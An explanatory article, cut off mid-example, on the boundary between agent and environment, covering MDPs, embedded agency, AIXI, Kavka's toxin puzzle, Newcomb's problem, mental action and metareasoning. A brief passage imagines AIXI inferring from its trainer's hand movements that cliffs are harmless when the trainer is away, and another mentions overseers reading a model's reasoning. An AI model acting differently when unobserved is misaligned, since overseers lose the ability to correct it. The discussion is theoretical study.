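# Thoughts as Actions: The Boundary Between Agent and Environment

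## The standard model of an agent and its environment

In artificial intelligence, an agent is the part of a model that receives observations and chooses actions. The environment is everything else in the model. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, depends on this division, and much of economics and decision theory depends on a similar one. The division is a simplification, because a person, a robot or a language model in a data centre is a physical part of the world it acts on. Its thinking takes time and energy and can leave traces that others detect, and damage to the brain or hardware can change or stop that thinking. Researchers who work on "embedded agency" ask how a theory of intelligence should account for these facts. Much of the debate is about whether thinking only prepares for action or is already a kind of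 action.

### The loop and the Markov decision process

In the standard model, an agent and its environment interact in numbered steps. At step t, the agent receives an observation, which in the simplest case is the complete state of the environment, Sₜ, and chooses an action, Aₜ. The environment then moves to a new state, Sₜ₊₁, and returns a number, the reward Rₜ₊₁, and the cycle repeats. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still presents this loop as central to the field. The agent's rule for turning observations into actions is its policy, written π(a | s), which gives the probability of choosing action a in state s.

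A Markov decision process, or MDP, formally describes the environment's half of the loop. It consists of states, actions, a rule for the starting state, a reward function and a transition function p(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, the field's standard textbook, gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go and recharge. Searching on a high battery leaves the charge high with some fixed probability and otherwise drops it to low. If the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

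The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. The quantity to maximise is the discounted return:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9. A robot can take a reward of 5 now and nothing at the next step, for a return of 5 + 0.9 × 0 = 5. Or it can take nothing now and 6 at the next step, for a return of 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The second return is higher, so the robot should wait. If γ were 0.8, waiting would return only 4.8, and the robot should take the 5 now.

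### Four assumptions

The model carries four assumptions about thinking:

1. Thinking costs nothing and takes no time.
2. Thoughts affect the world only through the action finally chosen.
3. The world affects the agent only through what it observes.
4. The agent need not appear in its own model of the world.

These rarely appear as axioms. They follow from what the functions π and p take as inputs, and from what they leave out.

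Thinking time doesn't affect discounting in the standard model, because the step number t rises by one only when the agent acts. The powers of γ therefore count actions, not seconds. The robot might take a microsecond or a week to work out that 5.4 is more than 5, and holding back would be worth 5.4 either way. If the calculation instead counted as one step with no reward, the 6 would arrive a step later and be worth 0.81 × 6 = 4.86, which is less than the 5 the robot could have had by grabbing without calculating.

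*META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) calls this feature of MDPs the "Implicit Pause-able Environment Assumption". In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Ramstedt and Pal (2019) call the usual arrangement turn-based, because the two sides alternate: the world stands still during the agent's choice, and the agent then sits idle until it receives a new observation. This describes a board game well, but not a moving car. In their alternative, the agent computes its next action while the environment responds to the current one, so every decision takes effect one step after the observation that prompted it. They also proved that an ordinary MDP can represent this arrangement if the modeller adds the pending action to the state. MDPs can therefore account for the effects of thinking time, although people mostly use them in a way that leaves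 these effects out. The alternative is still only a partial solution, because each decision takes exactly one step and the agent cannot choose how long to think.

Developers still normally train language-model agents in environments that wait while the model reasons. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider et al., 2026) compares this synchronous loop with a real-time loop, in which the environment updates after a fixed interval and the program enters a null action if the model has no action ready. The two loops are equivalent when the interval is long enough. The researchers trained a small model on synchronous versions of the video games Frogger and Snake, then tested it in real time. The model lost at least 97% of its reward as the interval shrank from 400 tokens of generated text to 50.

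The transition function p(s′ | s, a) encodes the assumption that an agent's thoughts affect the environment only through the action it chooses. The probability of the next state depends on the current state and the action, not on the computation that selected the action. A program that looks up its moves in a table has the same effect on an MDP as one that simulates ten thousand futures, if both choose the same moves.

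The environment is also limited in how it can affect the agent. The policy takes a state or a history of observations as input, and the transition function cannot modify the policy itself. Learning does change the policy, but the learning rule belongs to the agent and uses only the observations and rewards it receives. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a clean separation between agent and environment, with well-defined channels for actions and observations, as the typical assumption of single-agent reinforcement learning.

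The agent is absent from its own model because the states describe the environment and do not include the agent's policy. The can-collecting robot can plan with a variable for its battery and none for its own program. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, is also missing from its own model. It weighs all computable environments by simplicity, but AIXI is itself uncomputable, so it never considers a world that contains itself.

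### The Cartesian boundary

Two of these assumptions, that thoughts affect the world only through actions and that the world affects thoughts only through observations, together describe a strict boundary between agent and environment. In *Cartesian agent-environment boundary* (2016), the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defined it this way: only sensory information passes from environment to agent, and only motor outputs pass from agent to environment. The name recalls Descartes, who held that mind and matter are different substances. Yudkowsky gives examples of events that the definition rules out. A psychedelic mushroom alters the computations with which its eater thinks, as well as what the eater sees. An anvil dropped on one's own head disrupts those computations even more severely.

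*Cartesian agent*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, gives the usual formalisation, in which the agent and its environment are two separate Turing machines (idealised computers), each feeding its output to the other. A human being, by contrast, is part of the environment and made of the same kinds of atoms as the rest of it. An anvil dropped on a person's head would destroy the brain that would otherwise have received the pain signal.

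A defender of the standard model can handle the anvil fairly easily, because MDPs allow terminal states, after which no more reward arrives, and death can be one of them. The mushroom is harder to represent directly, because the model would need a state in which the policy itself computes differently, and p cannot change π. The defender can instead move the boundary between agent and environment so that the part of the brain the drug affects counts as environment.

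Redrawing the line is exactly what Sutton and Barto recommend, and on this point their textbook is less naive than the critics' foil. Their rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. A robot's motors and sensors therefore lie outside the agent, and so do a person's muscles and skeleton. Rewards lie outside too, even when something within the body computes them, because an agent that could set its own reward at will would have no task left. The boundary marks "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge". An agent may know everything about its environment and still find it difficult, as people who understand a Rubik's cube perfectly well still fail to solve it. Nor is the line fixed. Sutton and Barto ask their readers whether a driver's actions are movements of the pedals, torques on the tyres, twitches of muscle or choices of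 destination, and they let the answer depend on the task. (Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, shows that the choice can alter what a theory guarantees about one and the same program.)

They also write that "some actions might be totally mental or computational," such as those that control what an agent thinks about or where it directs its attention. States can be mental too, such as being unsure where an object is, and time steps need not cover equal amounts of real time. A designer can therefore add thought actions to an MDP. These change the agent's internal state, and the agent chooses them as it would choose an outward action. Each takes up a time step and can have a negative reward.

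This answers the objection that the framework cannot represent thinking, but two difficulties remain. The framework still assumes that the computation that selects the thought action is free and instantaneous. And if we apply the rule about control strictly to a brain that drugs and anvils can affect, every part of the brain ends up in the environment and nothing physical is left in the agent. These difficulties would probably not trouble Sutton and Barto. They call the MDP a considerable abstraction, concede that it may not usefully represent every decision-learning problem, and ask readers to look for exceptions as an exercise.

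### Alexei and Emmy

The best-known statement of the opposing view is *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Embedded Agency* compares two characters. One, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function that takes in button presses and puts out pixels. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head, in full detail. He may be unsure which game it is, but he knows how each possible game would respond to any input. He doesn't need to think about himself, since he is not in the game.

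Emmy is part of the world she is trying to improve. Her choice of action is itself a fact about that world, and she will take only one of the available actions, so it is not obvious what it means for her to pick the best one. She is smaller than her surroundings, so she cannot store a full model of them. She can rebuild herself, but may do it badly. A process she starts within herself to solve a sub-problem may also end up working against her.

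Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei and AIXI "dualistic": they stand outside their environment, behind a Cartesian boundary. Emmy is an embedded agent, a part of the world she acts on, and such agents have four features. They

- lack well-defined channels for input and output;
- are smaller than their environment;
- can reason about themselves and improve themselves;
- consist of parts similar to those of the environment.

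Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating the features as separate. Emmy can improve herself because she is made of parts. Because the world is much larger than she is, it may contain copies of her, and then it is unclear which outputs are hers.

Recent formal work makes some of this precise. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) places an agent's inputs, outputs and internal state within the state of a single environment, and shows that the size of the internal part limits the behaviour the agent can produce. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) bears on Emmy's trouble with choosing. A model of the environment alone takes actions as an input from outside, so Alexei can use his to ask what would happen if he pressed a different button. A joint model covers agent and environment together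 as a single process running by itself. It has no such input, so the question has to be defined in some other way.

An agent is embedded if it is somewhere in the world. This differs from embodiment, since research on embodied cognition holds that the kind of body a creature has shapes how it thinks. A chess program with no camera or arm is still embedded, because it runs on a processor that someone can unplug. The dualistic habit extends beyond reinforcement learning. According to the entry on embedded agency on the forum LessWrong, Bayesian theories of belief also implicitly separate the believer from the things believed in.

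### Three senses in which thinking is an action

People who say that thinking is an action may mean any of three things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the other two.

The mildest claim is that thinking uses time, energy, memory and money. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how the time spent thinking affects performance on 50 web and game tasks, including a live auction and a game of Snake. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70.0% of the tasks when the world was frozen while they reasoned, but 14.0% and 24.0% respectively when it kept running. Some of that loss reflects the speed of a company's servers, so the paper also reports a version in which simulated time advanced one second for every 64 tokens a model generated. In that version, the two models scored 30.0% and 34.0%. More reasoning could also lower a model's score under the simulated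 clock. Claude Opus 5 fell from 44.0% at low reasoning effort to 30.0% at high effort, although the extra effort had raised its score from 62.0% to 70.0% with the world frozen. Another model, Kimi-K3, gained from high effort both with the world frozen and under the simulated clock, so the effect of more thinking depends on the model as well as the task.

A different claim is that thinking changes the thinker. A person who works through a proof comes out with new beliefs. The change can also go deeper than beliefs. *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* includes among the problems of embedded agency an agent that deliberately rewrites its own source code, alongside one that accidentally drops a rock on its head. Thinking can change the thinker even if the Cartesian boundary is intact, since an agent fully separated from its environment could still change its own state of mind. The notation that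 Schneider and colleagues use for language-model agents separates changes to the agent from changes to the world. The model's reasoning joins the history that informs its later decisions, while the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the action.

The strongest claim is that thinking affects the world by some route other than the chosen output. A processor draws more power and gives off more heat when it works harder. A person's face can reveal a plan before they have decided on it. An overseer who reads a model's written reasoning may shut the model down because of a thought it never acted on. Tang and colleagues' auction includes no such effect, because the bidding continues whatever the model is thinking about and only the delay matters.

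Copies and predictors raise the same possibility more clearly. Someone who can predict Emmy's decision by working through the same reasoning may respond to her conclusion before she reaches it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine two robots of Emmy's model with the same source code and experiences, and ask whether the first should deliberate as though her decision controlled both. The robots exchange no signals, and whether the first robot's thinking affects the second depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself". Decision theorists disagree about where to draw it.

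## Imagined cases and the dispute over mental action

Much of the argument against the Cartesian boundary rests on four imagined cases. In two of them, an anvil and a mushroom alter a thinker without going through the senses. In the other two, Kavka's toxin puzzle and Newcomb's problem, someone gives out money based on what a person intends or will decide. None of the four bears on the assumption that thinking uses no resources.

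### The anvil and the mushroom

Suppose a robot that reasons as a Cartesian agent holds an anvil above the box containing its own computer and predicts what would happen if it let go. Yudkowsky points out that nothing in a Cartesian universe can kill the agent or modify its processing, so every prediction the robot makes has the form "I let go, and then I observe something". It may predict a bang followed by darkness, but it cannot predict that it will stop predicting. If it is curious about anvils, it therefore has a reason to drop this one.

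*The problem with AIXI*, a mock dialogue on LessWrong, considers fixes for Hutter's ideal agent. A defender of AIXI suggests giving it a scanner that reports the state of each of AIXI's transistors. The critic answers that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's readings but still be sure that damage to the transistors could not corrupt its memories, because none of its hypotheses makes its future behaviour depend on the transistors. The defender then suggests training AIXI with small punishments whenever it nears a cliff edge. But AIXI might suspect there is a large reward at the bottom and jump to check. It might also notice that the trainer's hand moves to a button just before each punishment, and infer that cliffs are harmless when the trainer is away.

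The critic argues that adding death to the list of hypotheses doesn't help much either. An agent that has only ever seen 0s and 1s will not come to expect a 2. Someone whose toaster had burned them all morning would expect another burn, not the end of the universe. People do better because each person thinks of themselves as one mind among many. They see others die, take drugs and suffer brain damage, and conclude that the same could happen to them.

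Some readers did not accept this. One commented that only constant supervision had kept their children from making the anvil kind of mistake. Another, who had discussed the problem with Hutter, said Hutter thought it would not matter in practice, because an agent with a camera can see its own hand holding the pen and build a model of its hardware from what it sees.

These replies have some force. The story shows that the robot's hypotheses leave out a fact, but not that the robot would be harmed, since an agent can avoid anvils for the wrong reasons. For example, people who believe they have an immortal soul generally still avoid such dangers.

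The anvil case contradicts the assumption that the world affects the agent only through the agent's observations. It is also a reason to include the agent in its own model, because an agent can't foresee this kind of damage without realising that the thing under the anvil is doing the thinking.

The mushroom breaks the same two assumptions, but whoever eats it keeps acting, following a different rule. Alcohol is an everyday example. A man is deciding whether to drive to a party. If he assumes that his judgement at midnight will be the same as it is now, he takes the car, since he can leave it there if he drinks too much. If he foresees that four drinks will make him worse at judging whether he has drunk too much, he takes the bus. To choose correctly, he needs a model of his own judgement and of how alcohol affects it.

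### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Gregory Kavka (1983) imagined an eccentric billionaire who offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. At midnight, a brain scanner you have every reason to trust will check whether you intend to drink the toxin the following afternoon. If it detects that intention, the billionaire will pay you a million dollars in the morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will be in your account hours before you would drink it.

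| | You drink in the afternoon | You don't drink |
|---|---|---|
| You intend to at midnight | $1 million and a day's illness | $1 million |
| You don't intend to | A day's illness | Nothing |

The best outcome is to intend to drink the toxin and then not drink it. But if that is your plan at midnight, you don't intend to drink it. At most, Kavka says, you intend to intend to. The contract rules out outside incentives, such as arranging for a hitman to kill you, or for your fortune to go to your least favourite political party, if you leave the vial full. It also rules out hypnotists and deliberate forgetting. As midnight approaches, you are gritting your teeth and repeating "I will drink that toxin."

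Kavka thinks intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for the act itself. If they were inner performances, you could watch the clock and perform one on time. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it. He concludes that intentions are "only partly volitional". Our reasons for action constrain what we can intend, just as our evidence constrains what we can believe.

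The philosopher David Gauthier argued that a rational person can win the million by intending to drink and then drinking. This plan brings a million dollars and a day's illness, which is far better than nothing, and a person who sincerely adopts it should carry it out. His argument depends on weighing the reasons the night before, when the plan that includes drinking is the best one a person could sincerely adopt, and not the next afternoon, when the money is in the bank and there is no reason left to drink.

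Philosophers who accept that you cannot form the intention to drink the toxin still disagree about why. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* divides the usual explanations into those that tie an intention to reasons for acting and those that tie it to a belief that one will act, or at least try. The paper rejects both as the ultimate explanation and looks for it in a constraint on how deliberation can produce intentions. Alfred Mele argues in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* that if a reason to intend could produce an intention, and the intention could then produce the drinking, someone would have drunk the toxin intentionally with no reason to drink it. It would then be wrong to define an intentional act as one done for a reason.

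The toxin puzzle violates the assumption that thoughts affect the world only through the action finally chosen, because the billionaire pays for the thought itself. A defender of the standard model might follow Sutton and Barto and add a thought action called "intend" to the agent's options at midnight. This gives a simple MDP with two decisions. Any planning program will find that the agent should intend to drink, collect the million, and then not drink, which is the plan Kavka says nobody can carry out. The model allows this plan because it treats the intention as something the agent can choose without regard to what it will do next.

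A better model would make the payment depend on the agent's policy for the afternoon. An agent whose policy is to drink gets a million dollars and a day's illness, and one whose policy is to abstain gets nothing. This favours Gauthier's answer, but only because the modeller now compares whole policies. Someone who compares actions one at a time will still choose not to drink in the afternoon.

### Newcomb's problem

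*Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) brought Newcomb's problem to philosophers' attention. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already guessed which you will do, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed you would take that box alone. Nozick asked his readers to imagine a being in whose predictions they had enormous confidence. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) makes the predictor right 90% of the time.

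| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking one box uses the predictor's record. Given that you take one box, there is a 90% chance that the million is there, so the expected value is 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. Given that you take both, the chance is 10%, and the expected value is 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

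The argument for taking both boxes compares the outcomes within each column of the table. The million is either there or it isn't, and nothing you do now can change that. In either column, taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 better off. Nozick supported this reasoning with the story of Joe, whose father is either Stu or Tom. Stu died of an inheritable disease genetically linked to an inclination toward academic work. Joe would like to be an academic, but he reasons that if he goes into athletics he is less likely to be Stu's son, and so less likely to fall ill. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career this way, because Joe's choice is only evidence about who his father is and cannot change it.

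One-boxers can reply that Joe's gene doesn't respond to his reasoning, whereas the predictor's guess does depend on yours. *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, gives a formal version of this reply based on logical decision theory, which tells agents to decide as though they were choosing the output of their own decision algorithm. Both the prediction and the choice depend on that output, so an agent who follows this rule takes one box. Schmidtz and Wright think the answer depends on what you know. They recommend taking both boxes if you are certain that your choice has no influence on the opaque box. If you can't rule out some influence, they think the stakes favour taking one.

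Philosophers remain divided. In the *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 31% of 1,071 philosophers favoured one box and 39% favoured two. Among 48 decision theorists, 21% favoured one box and 73% favoured two. The specialists' preference for two boxes may partly reflect who takes up decision theory and what their teachers believed.

Both sides have to give up part of the standard model. Even if the final choice has no effect on the boxes, the predictor responded to something about the chooser other than an action. In an MDP, this would mean that the starting state depends on the agent's policy, which is not an input to the rule for starting states. So a disposition to think in a certain way can affect the world before any action does. The two camps disagree about whether a person deliberating in front of the boxes should reason as if that disposition were still open. The problem also tells against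 leaving the agent out of its own model, since an agent with no model of its own decision process cannot explain why the predictor is so often right. (Self-models bring trouble of their own, such as the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent's proof about its own choice leads it to take $5 over $10.)

### Are these cases too strange to matter?

A common complaint is that our intuitions about infallible brain scanners and near-perfect predictors are worthless because nobody meets them. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) imagined an opponent who refuses to rely on intuitions about "goofball cases", and tried to show that little of the strangeness is essential.

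The predictor needn't be very good, for a start. Let p be its accuracy, M the million and K the thousand, and suppose that it is equally good at spotting people who take one box and people who take two. The expected value of one box is pM, and that of two is (1 − p)M + K. One box comes out ahead whenever

p > ½(1 + K/M)

With Newcomb's amounts, the threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. Lewis says the predictor also needn't guess in advance, as long as your choice doesn't affect the guess. Even a poor simulation of you could replace the predictor, and the most readily available simulation is another person in the same position.

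Lewis therefore imagined two people in separate rooms, each offered $1,000. Each also gets a million dollars if and only if the other declines the thousand. If both decline, they get a million each, and if both accept, they get $1,000 each. If only one accepts, that person gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each person does better by accepting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both accept than if both decline. Lewis wrote that Prisoners' Dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life". He would have taken the thousand himself, however alike the two people were.

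Other writers point to a more ordinary kind of prediction, in which people judge one another's honesty and nerve from faces, voices and pauses, often before the other person has acted. An interviewer may decide against a candidate who looks ready to back down. Someone who hesitates before answering "Do you love me?" has already given part of the answer. On this view, Newcomb's problem isolates one feature of how people deal with each other when they can partly read each other.

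There is some experimental support. *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques* reports that researchers predicted participants' choices in advance with 73% accuracy by analysing how they moved a computer mouse. With that accuracy and Newcomb's stakes, taking one box would yield $730,000 on average, and taking both would yield $271,000. Faces may be less informative than people suppose. Burgoon (2018), in *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar*, doubts the popular theory that fleeting expressions give liars away. The theory depends on a chain of assumptions about what liars feel and whether the feeling shows.

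The stakes in ordinary life are also usually less lopsided. If the large prize is only twice the small one, the threshold rises to 75%, and even by the one-boxer's method there is no longer a reason to take one box when the predictor is right 73% of the time. A job interview, moreover, resembles Newcomb's problem only if a different way of deciding would have changed the candidate's expression. If a candidate looks timid because of a lifelong stoop, deciding to be bold won't change the interviewer's impression, and the candidate is in Joe's position. People do read one another, as the reply claims, but it doesn't follow that most human decisions are Newcomb problems in any sense that should change what people choose.

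An imagined case can show that an assumption isn't true of all possible thinkers. For example, a single coherent story about a billionaire who pays for intentions shows that thoughts need not work only through actions. An imagined case can also separate two rules that normally give the same answer, such as "take the option that is better in every column" and "take the option with the highest expected value". It cannot measure how often the rules differ in practice or what an agent loses by ignoring the difference, and it can do little to settle which rule is right when careful readers have disagreed for more than fifty years. People can also disagree about whether a story is coherent. Richard Jeffrey, who developed the form of decision theory that recommends one box, once called Newcomb's problem a rock on which that approach must founder. He later decided that it wasn't a genuine decision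 problem and compared it to Escher's impossible staircase, as *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (Slezak, 2005) recounts.

### Is thinking something people do?

Kavka's puzzle suggests that people can't simply form an intention at will. Philosophers disagree about how far this extends to other thoughts. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, lists a claim by Pamela Hieronymi that forming beliefs and intentions is less than voluntary, unlike moving one's body. Galen Strawson went further in a 2003 essay. He allowed that people can set their minds at a problem, concentrate, or make themselves receptive, but wrote that "the rest is waiting, seeing if anything happens." On his view, judgements, decisions and ideas then arrive by themselves. *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* (Seli, 2017) quotes this passage and disputes it. *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity* (Wu) opens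 with another passage, in which Strawson calls the movement of reason to a decision a "distinctively rational reflex".

Christopher Peacocke holds nearly the opposite view. He counts deciding, judging, accepting, calculating, reasoning and trying as actions. According to Seli, Strawson would count only trying as an action.

Trying to recall a name is a good test case because it includes both effort and waiting. Suppose a woman at a party sees a man she used to work with and can't remember his name. She pictures the old office. She runs through the alphabet and silently says, "Daniel? Dennis?" After twenty seconds she gives up, and on the bus home, while she is thinking about dinner, the name David comes to her.

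Strawson's view easily accounts for this case. Picturing the office and keeping her attention on the task were things the woman did, but the name just came to her, after she had stopped trying. *Mental Actions*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a collection of essays on the topic, raises a related difficulty about imagining. A person who reaches for a cup first has the aim and then carries it out, but a person who has settled on exactly what to imagine seems to be imagining it already. Likewise, if the woman could aim at thinking "David" in particular, she would already have the name.

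Defenders of mental action can answer that her aim was less specific. She meant to recall his name, whatever it was, and she could succeed or fail at that. Mele distinguishes remembering something from bringing it about that one remembers it. Getting oneself to remember the name, by picturing the office or trying out initials, can be an action even if remembering it is not. This reply concedes much to Strawson about the moment when the name comes to mind, but not his conclusion that the thinker only waits.

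Seli's own objection is that Strawson sets the standard for action too high. Strawson argues that the results of thinking are not actions, because people bring them about only indirectly, by doing something else. Seli replies that people lack direct control even over the efforts that Strawson does count as actions. Bodily actions can be indirect too. A basketball player has no control over the ball once it leaves her hand, but we still say that she scored. If only the throw counted as her action, "action" would cover very little of what people do with their bodies either.

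Strawson also appeals to how thinking feels, which to him is like waiting. Seli suspects that Strawson's theory has shaped this feeling, and cites experiments in which beliefs alter the sense of control. Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley had two people jointly move a cursor around a screen of about 50 objects. One secretly worked for the experimenters and forced some of the stops. The other heard the name of the object where the cursor stopped through headphones, between 30 seconds before the stop and one second after it. The closer the name came before a forced stop, the more strongly participants reported having intended it.

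In a later experiment by Margaret Lynn and colleagues, participants who read essays arguing against free will then showed less "intentional binding", the tendency to perceive a voluntary movement and its effect as closer together in time than they are. Both experiments concerned bodily movements, so they bear on thought only by analogy. If beliefs can take away a feeling of control, they can presumably also supply one, so people who feel that they author their thoughts have no better evidence than Strawson has.

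### Control, speech and the forgotten name

In *The Problem of Mental Action*, Metzinger distinguishes mental action from mental behaviour more by whether the thinker can stop a thought than by where it comes from. A mental action has a conscious goal, usually to know something, and the thinker can suspend or end it. One of his examples is trying to retrieve a series of images from memory. Mental behaviour, such as mind-wandering, may serve a purpose, but the thinker has no conscious goal and cannot stop it while it lasts. Mental action is in this sense a form of epistemic self-control, by which Metzinger means control over what one comes to know.

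On this account, the woman's twenty seconds of searching were a mental action because she knew what she was after and could give up. Whatever brought the name to her on the bus was mental behaviour. Metzinger's test handles the example better than a choice between active and passive, because both kinds of process can end in the same thought. The drawback is that genuine mental action is rare on his account, and he calls the start of an action "a functionally adequate form of self-deception". He thinks people feel they have started a thought from nothing because its causes are hidden from them.

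Frankfort (2024), in *Inner speech and the nature of conscious thought*, makes the bolder claim that a thought in words is an act of silent speech, not a report of a thought that was already there. He relies on a distinction between basic actions, which people do directly, and non-basic actions, which they do by doing something else, as when someone turns on a light by pressing a switch. He argues that people likewise deliberate by saying things to themselves. The whole episode is intentional even though the individual utterances need no separate intentions.

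Frankfort acknowledges that answers often seem to come to us. The philosopher Keith Frankish concludes from this that reasoning is only partly intentional, because we ask ourselves the questions on purpose but quick, automatic processes supply the answers. Frankfort replies that reasoning is a kind of exploration. Explorers don't know what they will find, so finding it can feel passive, but each step is still part of something they are doing on purpose.

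This view fits part of the party case well. The woman plausibly said "Daniel?" and "Dennis?" to herself in order to find the name. The view explains less about her picturing the office, which needs no words, and Frankfort accepts that some people think without experiencing words. It also fits the bus case poorly. If "David" came as a silent word, she said it to herself without trying to say anything. Frankfort allows for words that pop into the head, and holds that some intentions form spontaneously, since a person who had to deliberate before forming any intention could never begin.

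All of these views are compatible with the claim that thinking uses time and energy. The woman's search, for example, took twenty seconds whether she was acting or waiting.

They do bear on the claim that thinking changes the thinker. Strawson can agree that she ends the evening knowing something she had forgotten at the party, but his view threatens the stronger idea that people change their own minds by choosing their thoughts. Peacocke, Mele and Metzinger defend versions of that idea. On Metzinger's account, a successful mental action gives the thinker new knowledge and usually leaves the world unchanged, but he applies the idea to only a small part of mental life. Frankfort extends it to all deliberate reasoning in words.

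The claim that thoughts can affect the world without going through a chosen action holds whichever view of mental action is correct. David may notice the woman's blank look and take offence whether she was performing a mental action or waiting for a reflex. A predictor could exploit a purely automatic train of thought as easily as a deliberate one. If Strawson is right, people are more exposed, because they have less control over the thoughts that others might detect.

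His view also fits the standard model fairly well. A modeller can include a thought action called "search memory" and let the transition function determine whether the woman recalls the name. By Sutton and Barto's rule about control, the boundary would then fall inside her head, and her memory would be part of the environment. She would still decide whether another ten seconds of searching was worth the awkwardness.

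## The theory of deciding what to compute

Deciding whether to go on searching one's memory is an example of metareasoning, or deciding which computations to carry out and when to stop and act. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that expected utility theory does not account for this. To comply with the theory, someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to work out the digit, even if the work cost more than the prize. In the same passage, which Barton Lipman quotes at the start of *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman (1991)), Savage asks whether the theory can allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?" Theorists have since shown how to include this cost, but the paradox has been harder to resolve.

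### Costs and benefits of computation

The mathematician I. J. Good had already named the two standards of rationality. Type I rationality follows the axioms of decision theory regardless of how much time and effort the reasoning takes, while Type II rationality takes that time and effort into account. In 1968 Good proposed using the Type II standard to control a chess program's search. In the economics of information, a test or survey is worth paying for only if its result might change what you do. James Matheson saw, also in 1968, that a computation could be valued in the same way.

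Eric Horvitz took this up while working on medical computing at Stanford, because exact probabilistic reasoning about a patient can take far longer than the patient can safely wait. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) divides the "comprehensive value" of a computation into an object-related part, the benefit of a better answer, and an inference-related part, the loss from delay. In his example, a program in an intensive-care unit estimates the probability that a patient has some condition. The estimate gets more precise the longer the program runs, but the patient is gasping for breath in the meantime. The comprehensive value therefore rises to a peak and then falls, and the program should stop at the peak. If the patient gets worse, the peak comes earlier, and a crude method that improves quickly at the start can become a better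 choice than a slower, more precise one.

Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, put this into a formula. Let v describe the quality of the present result and r the resources spent so far, and let v′ and r′ be the same quantities after more computing. The expected value of computation is

EVC = Σ p(v′ | r′) u(v′, r′) − u(v, r)

where the sum runs over the results the extra computing might produce and u is the comprehensive value. Their case is a 75-year-old woman with sudden breathing difficulty, who may be in respiratory failure or only in mild distress. Without a ventilator, failure could lead to cardiac arrest. A ventilator she doesn't need could mean weeks of weaning and a risk of pneumonia. There is some probability of failure above which the ventilator is the better choice. More computing can help her only if it might carry the estimate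 across that threshold.

For simple cases the stopping time has an exact solution. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, consider an answer whose quality after t seconds is 1 − e^(−kt), which climbs steeply at first and then levels off. If each second of delay costs c, the best time to stop is

t* = ln(k/c) / k

With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the program should think for 9.16 seconds. Doubling the delay penalty c cuts this to 2.23 seconds and lowers the net value of thinking from 0.23 to 0.02. If c is at least k, the program should act immediately.

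These models are mostly about how long to run a given procedure. In work published between 1988 and 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald studied how a program should choose which computation to do next. They gave the program an explicit model of what each possible computation might reveal and treated the whole deliberation as a sequence of decisions. They used the result to control search in a program that plays Othello.

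### The metalevel decision problem

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, turned this into an MDP of its own, one level above the problem the agent is trying to solve. They define it as follows:

- A state is the list of results the agent's computations have returned so far, which fixes what it now believes about each option.
- An action is either a computation or a special action, written ⊥, that stops the deliberation and takes the option that currently looks best.
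- A computation leads to a new state with the probability the agent now assigns to its result.
- Each computation has a reward of −c, and stopping has a reward equal to the expected worth of the best-looking option.

A policy for this MDP is a rule for deciding what to compute and when to stop. Its value is the expected worth of the option the agent finally chooses, minus c times the expected number of computations. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) use the same construction with belief states. They define the value of computation in the standard way, as the expected improvement in the decision from performing a computation and continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computing involved. The agent should stop when no computation has a positive value.

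Suppose an agent must choose between two options. Option A is worth 0.5. Option B is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, so its expected value is also 0.5. The agent can run one computation, which reveals exactly what B is worth.

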